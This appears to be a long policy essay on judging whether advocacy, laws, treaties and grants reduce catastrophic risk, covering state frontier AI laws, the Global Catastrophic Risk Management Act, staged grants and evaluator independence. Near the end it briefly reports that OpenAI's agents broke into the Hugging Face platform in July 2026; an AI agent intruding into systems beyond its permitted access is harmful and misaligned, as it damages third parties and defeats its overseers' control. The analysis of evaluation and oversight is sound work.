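In contribution analysis, a method developed by John Mayne, the evaluator writes down how the group is supposed to have influenced the law, then lists other possible causes, such as a recent disaster or a governor's own plans. They collect evidence on each step, draft the most plausible account, look for its weakest point and collect more evidence there. The evaluator then judges whether the group was one of the causes, but doesn't estimate its percentage of the credit.

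Process tracing tests the individual steps. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished a hoop test, which a claim must pass to survive, from a smoking gun, which is evidence that would nearly settle the claim in its favor. If a group says its draft of a bill was decisive, one hoop test is whether the bill's author had the draft before fixing the text. If not, the claim is almost certainly false. But legislators receive many drafts, so having one proves little. An internal memo in which the author's staff say they built the bill on the draft would be a smoking gun. Few offices keep such memos, so the lack of one would hardly count against the group.

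Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change an evaluator's belief. In an invented example, the evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a group's draft was decisive, or odds of 1 to 4. The bill's text closely matches the draft, which is four times as likely if the draft was decisive than if it wasn't. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, or 50%. The table shows how either of two further searches would change that 50%.

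| Evidence sought | Chance of finding it if the draft was decisive | Chance if it wasn't | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author had the draft before fixing the text | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| An internal memo says staff built the bill on the draft | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The 20% starting figure should reflect the group's whole record. A group that sends out twenty drafts and shows its funder the one that resembles a law should start lower. The evaluator should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. An aide's memory that the bill resembled the draft, for example, adds almost nothing to a comparison of the texts. Someone who doubts the claim should help set the likelihoods before anyone opens the files, because a friendly evaluator can easily decide afterwards that a match was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

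Dates can sometimes settle part of a claim of influence. In August 2022, former national security officials wrote an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022) urging passage of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the US government to assess and plan for such risks. The article mentions the bill by name, so it can't have inspired it, though it may have won the bill some votes. Congress then passed the Act as part of the annual defence bill, so the final vote is little evidence of support for the Act itself. The earlier bill, described in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have created an interagency committee, but the enacted version only requires two officials to coordinate with other agencies. Anyone who claims to have shaped the Act should be able to explain that change.

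Other dates are only weak evidence of influence. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* reports that Global Shield, an advocacy group it funds, held a summit on the Act in September 2024, and that RAND published an assessment of the risks afterwards. This sequence doesn't show that the summit helped produce the assessment, because the Act already required one and RAND had to do the research before publishing. The summit may have drawn more attention to the results, which an evaluator could check by asking the members of Congress who attended.

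### Three state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models, and the origins of these laws are a good test of the method.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. The group published its report in June 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener then amended a new bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and Newsom signed it that September. The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project had formally sponsored the bill. Sponsorship shows that they had access to Wiener, so they pass the hoop test. But the academics' report is a strong rival explanation for the text, and it also helps explain why Newsom signed this bill after vetoing the earlier one. The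 AI company Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in its final weeks, too late to explain the bill's main provisions, though the endorsement may have made signing easier.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A New York clause that matches California's is therefore weak evidence that the New York bill's supporters were influential. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is better evidence, since it was in the June version and California allows 15 days. Opponents can have influence too, so an evaluator could also try to find out who asked for the maximum fine for a first violation to be cut from $10 million to $1 million between the two versions.

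The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Illinois legislators can't have copied that requirement from the other two laws, but the idea already existed, since California's vetoed bill contained a similar one. Illinois also uses "witness slips" to record who supports and opposes each bill. These would show an evaluator which groups took a position, but not whether they influenced any legislator.

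The laws' effects will be easier to study because companies must produce records to comply. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main duties. Since January 2026, California has required companies to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require frameworks and incident reports from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires audits from 2028.

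Several companies had published safety frameworks before any state required one, so the existence of a framework is not an effect of the law. An evaluator should compare the 2025 versions with later ones and record which commitments became stricter, which became looser and which have a named person responsible.

Incident counts are hard to interpret alone, because a rise may mean more accidents, more use of AI or more honest reporting. The audits could help to separate these. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, and auditors who search independently find 15, of which 10 are among the 20 reported. This suggests that developers report about two thirds of incidents, so the true total is around 30. If reports rise to 40 the next year and the estimated total rises to 50, the share of incidents reported has risen from about 67% to 80%, but incidents have also increased. The calculation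 fails if auditors start from the developers' own lists, because they would then find mostly the same incidents and conclude that reporting is nearly complete.

Even with good records, researchers won't be able to isolate the effect of one state's law, because the largest developers will fall under all three laws and smaller companies differ from them in too many ways for a fair comparison.

### Whether the institution changed behaviour

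Judging an institution only by its founding can mislead, because some institutions barely function afterwards. Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee in 2009 to coordinate how agencies use emergency powers over industry. Jared Brown, the head of Global Shield, told the Senate that the committee had failed to produce the regular reports the law requires (Brown, 2025, *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*). Brown was arguing for strengthening the committee, but his claim about the reports is easy to verify.

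The best comparative evidence on whether institutions change behaviour concerns treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) spent ten years reviewing studies that measured treaties' effects. As Hoffman explained for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, then combined the estimates from the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis. Their paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked.

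Enforcement was the one adjustable feature that seemed able to improve the results of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security. Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Enforcement covers more than sanctions, and *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a 2016 plan for a related review, counted legal penalties, fines and public "naming and shaming". That plan already included a comparison by strength of enforcement, so the researchers probably thought of the comparison before seeing their results.

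*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* reports that Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties tend to work more through socialisation and norms than through lengthy legal processes. An evaluator should therefore look for early changes in what officials say and do rather than wait for court cases.

The finding on enforcement is plausible but may overstate what enforcement can do. Governments are more willing to accept penalties for breaking rules they already mean to keep, so treaties with enforcement might have done better even without it. The review also covers only those treaties, out of more than 250,000, whose effects somebody had measured. A treaty against a rare catastrophe would give researchers too few events to study. Backers of such a treaty still can't fairly dismiss the review on those grounds, because they have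 no better evidence. A funder should start by assuming that a new treaty without enforcement will probably disappoint, and ask its designers why theirs is different.

### Ozone and biological weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and later set up a fund to pay poorer members' costs. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and production of the main chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

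Scientists can check compliance without relying on governments' reports, because they can measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China using further measurements, and emissions then fell again. The evidence that the changed behaviour lowered risk is also unusually good. In a 2009 simulation of a world without the controls, about two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

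The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped found it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin admitted this only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, and negotiations collapsed. Members are supposed to send declarations each year, but many don't, and nobody routinely checks the ones that arrive.

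According to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, independent inspection matters so much in disarmament because all countries have an interest in each member keeping its promise. The Biological Weapons Convention has more than 180 members, but that number doesn't show how many comply. The convention may still have done some good. No government now openly defends having biological weapons, and the ban may have kept some from starting a programme. An evaluator could look for declassified records of governments that considered a programme and decided against it.

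Enforcement explains only part of the contrast between the two treaties. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory and may release nothing that outsiders can measure. Inspectors would strengthen the convention but would have a much harder job than the scientists who sample the air.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

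The 2022 Act is the closest thing the United States has to a law on catastrophic risk in general. Its main duties, set out in the U.S. Code, fall on the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The table's last column lists evidence that would suggest carrying out each duty had lowered risk.

| Duty | Deadline | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|
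| Report to Congress on catastrophic and existential risk | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | Agencies changed a budget or plan because of it |
| Add a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans | None | Supplies, staff or agreements that exist because of it |
| Test the strategy in a national exercise | One year after adding the strategy | Failures become rarer when agencies repeat the exercise |
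| Report to Congress on the exercise | One year after the exercise | Agencies fix the failures that it revealed |

The missing deadline for the strategy matters because the deadline for the exercise depends on the strategy, and the deadline for the final report depends on the exercise. If the department never adds the strategy, it never misses either deadline. The Act also gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

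RAND carried out the assessment for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) say they did it because the Act required it, which is strong evidence that the Act changed what the government did. They studied the hazards that the Act gives as examples: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, find the Act's criteria for choosing these hazards unclear. The Act also defines existential risk as human extinction only, which excludes a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

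Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The risk from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets should stay level or fall, while human activity seems to be raising the other four risks they assessed. They are much less sure about AI, for which they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They recommend more federally funded research, more international cooperation, and plans for hazards whose risks are well enough understood.

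The Act asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities, perhaps because estimates for nuclear war vary so widely. They put the chance of a supereruption at 1 in 15,000 a year, or about 0.2% over 30 years. They put the chance of a comet or asteroid strike large enough to devastate the whole planet at about 1 in 10 million a year, or 3 in a million over 30 years. The estimates they cite for nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. If the risk is constant, the range over 30 years is from almost zero to about 38%.

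A total would therefore depend almost entirely on the hazards with the weakest evidence. Omitting the total was honest, but it makes the Act harder to evaluate. Even if the government halved the risk of nuclear war, the change would be too small to detect in a range that wide, and the next report isn't due for years. An evaluator will learn more by checking whether agencies followed the recommendations, for example by comparing federal spending on this research before and after 2024.

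RAND published its assessment at least nine months after the deadline for the report to Congress. Founders Pledge says the assessment formed the basis of the department's own report, but it describes no further results of the Act. An evaluator should next ask the department whether the strategy exists and when it was added to the emergency plans. Those plans may not be public, so a lack of public information doesn't by itself prove failure.

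Some related work has continued, including a study on recognising catastrophes early that RAND published for the department in November 2026. *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Roberts, 2026) offers emergency managers eight warning factors and a set of diagnostic questions. These questions could speed up a response if managers use them and have staff to send.

FEMA's condition makes that doubtful. In August 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, reported that FEMA had cut staff without considering the effect on future disasters and had no strategic workforce plan (Newhouse 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*). The GAO also found the agency at risk of failure and working "in uncertainty and confusion" (Frank 2026, *Democrats slam Trump after GAO finds ‘critically low staffing’ at FEMA*). In late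 September FEMA's head issued a memorandum that essentially redefined "emergency management", which Gardner thinks could upend the agency's mission (Gardner 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*).

None of this shows that the Act made anything worse, since FEMA might have lost the same staff without it. But the Act relies on FEMA to run the exercise and help write the strategy, so the cuts make the Act less likely to lower risk. So far, the Act has produced a useful assessment, but its effect on risk is unproven.

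### Substitutes for observed catastrophes

An exercise can test part of that link before a disaster happens. The Act requires the strategy to assume that infrastructure is down, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are busy elsewhere. A serious exercise would keep those conditions and measure something specific, such as how many people FEMA could supply with water on the fifth day. The organisers should set the passing mark beforehand and keep the details of the exercise from the participants.

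A good record in exercises is weaker evidence than it looks. If a plan passes ten independent exercises in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Getting that limit below 5% would take about 60 passes in a row. Repeated exercises are more useful for finding faults and seeing whether agencies fix them.

Agencies often don't fix the faults that exercises reveal. Exercise Cygnus, a British drill for an influenza pandemic in 2016, showed that the country couldn't cope with a severe one. That was a better warning than Britain's high international rankings, but many of the drill's recommendations were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. The United States began its current National Level Exercise in April 2026. According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service found that the government has no formal system for tracking lessons from one exercise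 to the next, and that agencies run separate drills without coordinating. An evaluator could build a simple tracking system by listing the faults found in each exercise and counting how many recur.

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they can reveal a change sooner. Suppose an accident becomes a disaster only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten. Out of 1,000 accidents, about 27 will be near misses in which exactly two safeguards fail, and about one will be a disaster. If a new regulator halves each failure rate, near misses fall to about 7 per 1,000 accidents, which good records would show within a few years. Disasters fall from one in 1,000 accidents to one in 8,000, a change nobody could observe directly.

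The number of near misses can also fall while the main danger stays the same. If one power cut would disable all three safeguards, staff training may prevent most small failures without making that power cut less likely. The evaluator needs to know how each near miss happened as well as how many there were.

People must also be willing to report near misses. American pilots report theirs confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the aviation regulator. Without such records, governments tend to wait for actual harm before acting. Several of the officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought that governance of catastrophic risk was highly reactive, and that it took a sizeable disaster to bring about better systems.

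Stress tests can cover events that have never happened, even as near misses. For AI policy, Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making, in which analysts run a plan through hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. The futures should include combinations of events that existing plans treat separately, such as a cyberattack that also disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. Analysts can assess an institution by running the same futures with and without it. If an emergency office keeps hospitals supplied in 620 of 1,000 futures and the old arrangements did so in 500, the office helps in the model. This doesn't mean that the office cuts the real chance of failure by 12 percentage points, because the analysts chose the futures and they are not equally likely.

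### Meeting the target without lowering the risk

An institution that knows how others will judge it can raise its score without improving anything else. Countries report their own readiness for health emergencies to the World Health Organization each year, so a government can raise its score by rating itself more generously. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question these reports because governments can manipulate them. Outside evaluations exist, but they are voluntary and few countries make much use of them.

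This can happen without any dishonesty. Mengesha warns that an AI company's safety policy can meet all its internal standards and still fail in a real crisis, and that warning systems decay into periodic check-ins without continued funding. Likewise, the Department of Homeland Security could write the strategy, run the exercise and deliver every report the 2022 Act requires even if FEMA had too few people to carry out the strategy.

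Evaluators can guard against misleading targets by pairing each one with a test that the institution doesn't control. If a regulator reports that 95% of DNA suppliers have a screening policy, but a random sample of them catches only 40% of an evaluator's mock orders, the policies often fail in practice. The evaluator should change the orders each year, or suppliers will learn to recognise the test.

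Lowering one risk can raise another. Many of the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying ones turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, nearly thirty years after the Montreal Protocol was agreed, its members decided to phase those down too. They could correct the problem because the treaty already had regular meetings, scientific panels and a procedure for adding new chemicals.

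## Deciding what to fund and who checks the results

A funder considering a cross-cutting proposal should compare it with the best direct work the same money could buy, after adjusting both estimates for error. The result of the comparison can depend on whether the funder pays all the money at once or in stages.

### A three-stage grant

Suppose a group asks for $2 million to build a team that writes forecasts and response plans for the emergency agencies of four countries. The funder's best alternative is a project that tests DNA suppliers with mock orders. One unit is the benefit of spending $1 million on that project. The funder thinks the forecasting team has a 20% chance of succeeding and would be worth eight units if it did.

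Paid all at once, the team has an expected value of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units for $2 million, or 0.8 units per $1 million. The DNA project is better. But the funder could also divide the money like this:

| Stage | Payment | What the funder must observe before paying more | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at one agency | $200,000 | The agency departs from its written intentions in at least 2 of 11 decisions | Month 9 |
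| Expansion to four agencies | $600,000 | At least two agencies agree to pay a quarter of the next year's costs | Month 24 |
| Full programme | $1.2 million | In surprise exercises, at least three agencies supply 20% more people than in a baseline exercise | Month 42 |

Assume that a team that would work has an 80% chance of passing the check after the trial, and the same chance after the expansion. A team that wouldn't work has a 30% chance each time. Overall, 40% of such teams would pass the trial and 20% would reach the full programme, so the funder can expect to spend

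$200,000 + 0.4 × $600,000 + 0.2 × $1.2 million = $680,000

The chance that the team works and passes both checks is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%, which makes the expected benefit about 1.02 units. That is 1.5 units per $1 million, so the staged grant beats the DNA project.

The checks wrongly stop 36% of the teams that would have succeeded. If waiting for the results also reduced the benefit by more than about a third, the DNA project would again be the better choice. The funder might be able to pay for the DNA project in stages too, which could raise its return.

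The trial's pass mark of at least two changed decisions out of 11 helps distinguish a good team from a poor one. A team that changes one decision in four has an 80% chance of passing, and a team that changes one in ten has a 30% chance. If the trial covered only four decisions and required one change, those chances would be 68% and 34%, and the result would barely distinguish the two. The funder should therefore work out how many decisions it needs to observe before setting the size of the first payment.

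If the team fails the trial, the chance that it works drops from 20% to about 7%. Further spending would then buy only about 0.4 units per $1 million, even with the later check in place, so the funder should stop. The $200,000 has already been spent and shouldn't affect the decision. The funder can promise three months' wages if it ends the grant, because a team that expects to close immediately has a strong reason to hide bad news. Somebody other than the team and the person who approved the grant should read the agencies' records.

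### One officer or several evaluators

A single programme officer can decide quickly, but nobody corrects the officer's blind spots. Hazell (2026) explains in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that officers also create grants, for example by headhunting founders. An officer who recruited the founder and shaped the plan is partly judging their own work. Because there are so few AI safety grantmakers, it may be hard to find another who knows the subject and has no tie to the founder.

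The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines several people's judgments using the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), six recommenders advised the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute in a round in late 2023. Each recommender states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at each level of funding. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, each time assigning money where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. If an applicant badly needs $100,000 but has little use for more, further money goes to other applicants once it has that amount. Funders can simulate what would happen if they gave one recommender more money to allocate and another less.

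Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, opens a similar process to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected $15 million to $25 million in the first round, including $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it. Evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them, and donors can rank projects, evaluators or both. Donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $3 million, another has $1 million, and both want a project to receive $200,000. They pay $150,000 and $50,000. But if the smaller donor leaves the project off the list, the larger one pays the full $200,000, so donors still have a reason to let others pay.

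How an organiser combines judgments matters more than the number of evaluators. The table uses two hypothetical projects, one unusual but excellent and the other harmful. Each evaluator has a 20% chance of recognising the excellent project and a 5% chance of mistaking the harmful one for excellent. The figures assume evaluators make mistakes independently.

| Who must favour the project | Chance of funding the excellent one | Chance of funding the harmful one |
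|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of six evaluators | 74% | 26% |
| At least four of six evaluators | 1.7% | 0.009% |

Both the S-process and Lightcone Commons are closest to the middle row, since one enthusiastic evaluator can direct money to a project that the others dislike. This helps find neglected ideas but makes it harder to keep out dangerous ones. Nobody in Lightcone Commons can veto another donor's grant, so a donor who uses it needs a separate test for serious harm.

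When evaluators influence one another, more of their mistakes are shared. Lightcone Commons staff rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. A reader of Habryka's post asked whether staff would end up directing the money through their own criteria. The platform could hide the stars until evaluators have submitted a first ranking, then let them debate and revise it.

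Combining judgments takes longer than asking one officer. Habryka planned a round every three months, with the first round's decisions due two months after the deadline, and hoped to move to monthly rounds later. For urgent cases, donors can give chosen people budgets for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round also favours it, the first $10,000 of the round's award goes back into that person's budget, so fast grants that the round would have made anyway don't reduce the budget.

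Having several evaluators makes it harder for one of them to favour a friend unnoticed, but conflicts of interest remain. The evaluators for the first round included Habryka, who runs the platform, and Caleb Parikh, who runs two funds that each planned to contribute about $2 million. Habryka's organisation also raises money from donors in the same field. Manifund, a site where people given budgets by donors publish their grants and reasons, lists $135,000 in grants to his organisation from four such people.

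Evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn 2% of the money donors send through them, or $60,000 on $3 million. This pays them for winning donors' trust, which is easier to do quickly than judging grants correctly. Holding back half the fee until an outsider has checked a sample of the grants would give evaluators more reason to care about results.

### Open calls and payment after results

An open call can reach people whom no grantmaker knows, but somebody has to judge the applications. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. At half an hour each, reading every application once would take one person about eight working weeks. The organiser turned down some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth, and others because of complicated conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy warned applicants to one of its open calls that it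 might have to pause the call if it lacked the staff to evaluate applications.

Calls for proposals can still be quick. For its 2026 call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, worth about $10 million, Astralis Foundation asked for an initial application that takes less than an hour and promised final decisions within eight weeks. A short form saves applicants time but gives reviewers little information, so they may rely on names they recognise. Hiding applicants' names during the first reading would reduce that risk.

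Paying projects after they produce results should reduce prediction errors, because the funder judges what a project did instead of what it promised. In one version, investors cover a project's costs up front by buying "impact certificates", and they are paid if a funder later decides that the project did good. The investors bear the risk that the project fails.

This works poorly when the results are hard to see. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, someone assessing a project to build a market in these certificates gave it a 5% to 10% chance of being worth more than $1 million. Another participant pointed out that this value still depended mostly on future impact. A funder has the same difficulty when it pays a project years later for having probably lowered the risk of a pandemic.

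Paying for projects after their results are known also encourages gambling, since investors collect if a project does good but don't pay if it does harm. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $1 million of harm. Its expected benefit is zero, but its certificates could be worth up to $500,000. The method is safest for harmless products with visible users, such as a public database. Sellers and investors both have a reason to exaggerate, so someone who holds no certificates should judge the result.

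### Should there be a GiveWell for this work?

GiveWell publishes its grants, its cost-effectiveness models and a list of its mistakes, so donors can check how it reached its estimate that the $427 million it directed in 2025 will save 86,000 lives (GiveWell, 2026). In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for something similar for AI safety, such as an estimate of how much a $10 million donation to a given charity would lower the risk of extinction.

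Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce such an estimate with anything like GiveWell's rigour, because readers would disagree about the inputs and different inputs would give radically different answers. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before working on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that the field moves too fast. One of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, whereas an AI policy group can lose much of its value after one election. Zabel also thought that probably few small and medium-sized donors would use the analysis.

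These are good reasons not to expect precision, but rough estimates are still worth publishing. Dickens himself thinks people undervalue them, and publishing them can expose errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. In the discussion, he linked to his model of a benchmark that tests how AI systems treat animals. About two hours later, another participant replied that the benchmark had cost roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed.

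Neel Nanda, another participant, suggested stating the worldview first and then estimating what an extra $1 million would do if that worldview were true. A donor who rejects the worldview can ignore the estimate. This answers part of Zabel's objection, because donors who disagree about the value of future generations could each use the estimate that fits their views.

Finding people to do the work is a harder problem. Austin Chen of Manifund wrote in the same discussion that few people have the skill, and that criticising colleagues in a tight-knit field takes a thick skin. Many of the people able to judge AI safety research work for its funders or grantees. But simpler checks, like those in the outside audit of training programmes, don't require that expertise. For the research, a funder could pay experts from neighbouring fields to help judge it.

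Outsiders can't read some of the existing analysis, such as Coefficient Giving's reported evaluations of MATS. On Lightcone Commons, donors can read most evaluations but applicants can't. Chen thought Open Philanthropy and Longview had little incentive to publish, because they would get their money anyway and publishing would expose them to criticism.

Confidentiality has some benefits. A reviewer can say in a private report that a founder manages people badly, but publishing that about a group of four could end the founder's career. A funder can leave out such personal judgements and still publish what it predicted, what it observed and whether it renewed the grant. Delaying publication by a year would protect ongoing negotiations.

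Funders can be frank in public about how they choose grants. On Manifund, Joel Becker published his reasons for giving $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had "extremely heavily influenced" his view. If readers find that several donors relied on the same colleagues, they will know not to count those grants as separate endorsements. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants collected from public sources, can help outsiders find such overlaps, though it can't show which grants worked.

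Money shouldn't be the obstacle to independent evaluation, since 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026 would provide over $10 million. Several funders could pay into a common pool and let a separate board choose the evaluators and the grants to examine. If funders chose their own evaluators, the evaluators would know that a harsh report might lose them their next contract.

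### Money from AI companies' shares

Zabel's point about the lack of smaller donors may soon be out of date. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This figure is based on an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and assumes that donors would spend 10% of those assets each year. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes that Anthropic has since gone public.

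The people who check AI companies could end up depending on those companies' share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of advanced AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the break-in. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

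Chen's first question is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. If giving fell in proportion, $40 billion a year would become $8 billion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who are longer-standing donors, are also heavily invested in AI, so they might not be able to fill the gap.

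Another commenter suggested that this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be much less useful if AI stalled. That is partly right, but pandemics and nuclear weapons would be as dangerous as before, and work on them depends on some of the same donors. A crash could also happen without AI stalling. Chen mentions that the government could shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival system. The need for scrutiny could then grow while the money for it disappeared.

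Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early. A foundation with $100 million in AI shares would have $20 million left after an 80% fall, or $60 million if it had first moved half into cash. But if the shares doubled, moving half into cash would leave it with $150 million instead of $200 million.

Selling shares also weakens the donors' financial interest in what evaluators find, but critics have other concerns. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Pirate Wires expects the new donors to rely on a small group of advisers, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that want AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and finds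 the same names at several of them. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and directed Longview's AI programme.

Evaluators who have worked at an AI company may have a conflict of interest, but their past employment isn't evidence that they have softened a finding. They also know where to look for problems. They should disclose their ties, and someone without such ties should review their conclusions.

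Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has nearly the opposite complaint. She has mapped hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate or halt advanced AI, and argues that much of their money comes from a few donors linked to effective altruism. Fortune (2025) reports her estimate that these donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. The White House adviser David Sacks cited her research, and Open Philanthropy pushed back. Her total covers research as well as attempts to reduce the risk, so it is a poor measure of spending on campaigns for regulation. But she and Williams are both right to worry that a few donors have so much influence.

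Berger rejects the idea that his organisation is "the Anthropic Foundation", and says it doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. His stronger argument is that companies shouldn't regulate themselves and government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, so philanthropy can pay for expertise until governments are ready to regulate. Coefficient Giving also wants more funders, partly because Good Ventures turns down some grants that its staff consider outstanding. An evaluator that disagreed with one funder could then turn to another, though this would offer little protection from a crash if all the funders held AI shares.

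There is also a democratic objection to private donors paying for this scrutiny, even if they do it well. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes a July 2026 event at which Berger discussed AI money and democracy with the political theorist Rob Reich. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority behind them. This is a good argument for funding unpopular research but a weaker one for paying for checks on powerful companies, since those checks are supposed to serve the whole public.

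Funders who pay for scrutiny of AI companies should also be careful with staged grants. An evaluator needs to know that a harsh report won't end its funding, so grant payments should depend on whether it publishes competent work on time, never on what it concludes. Several years of guaranteed money would help it survive an angry donor or a fall in share prices.

The investigation of OpenAI's agents was an easy test of the evaluators' independence, because Coefficient Giving is a favourite of executives at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Outsiders will learn more when Anthropic has a serious accident. They could then compare the reports of evaluators who depend on Anthropic's wealth with those of evaluators who don't.
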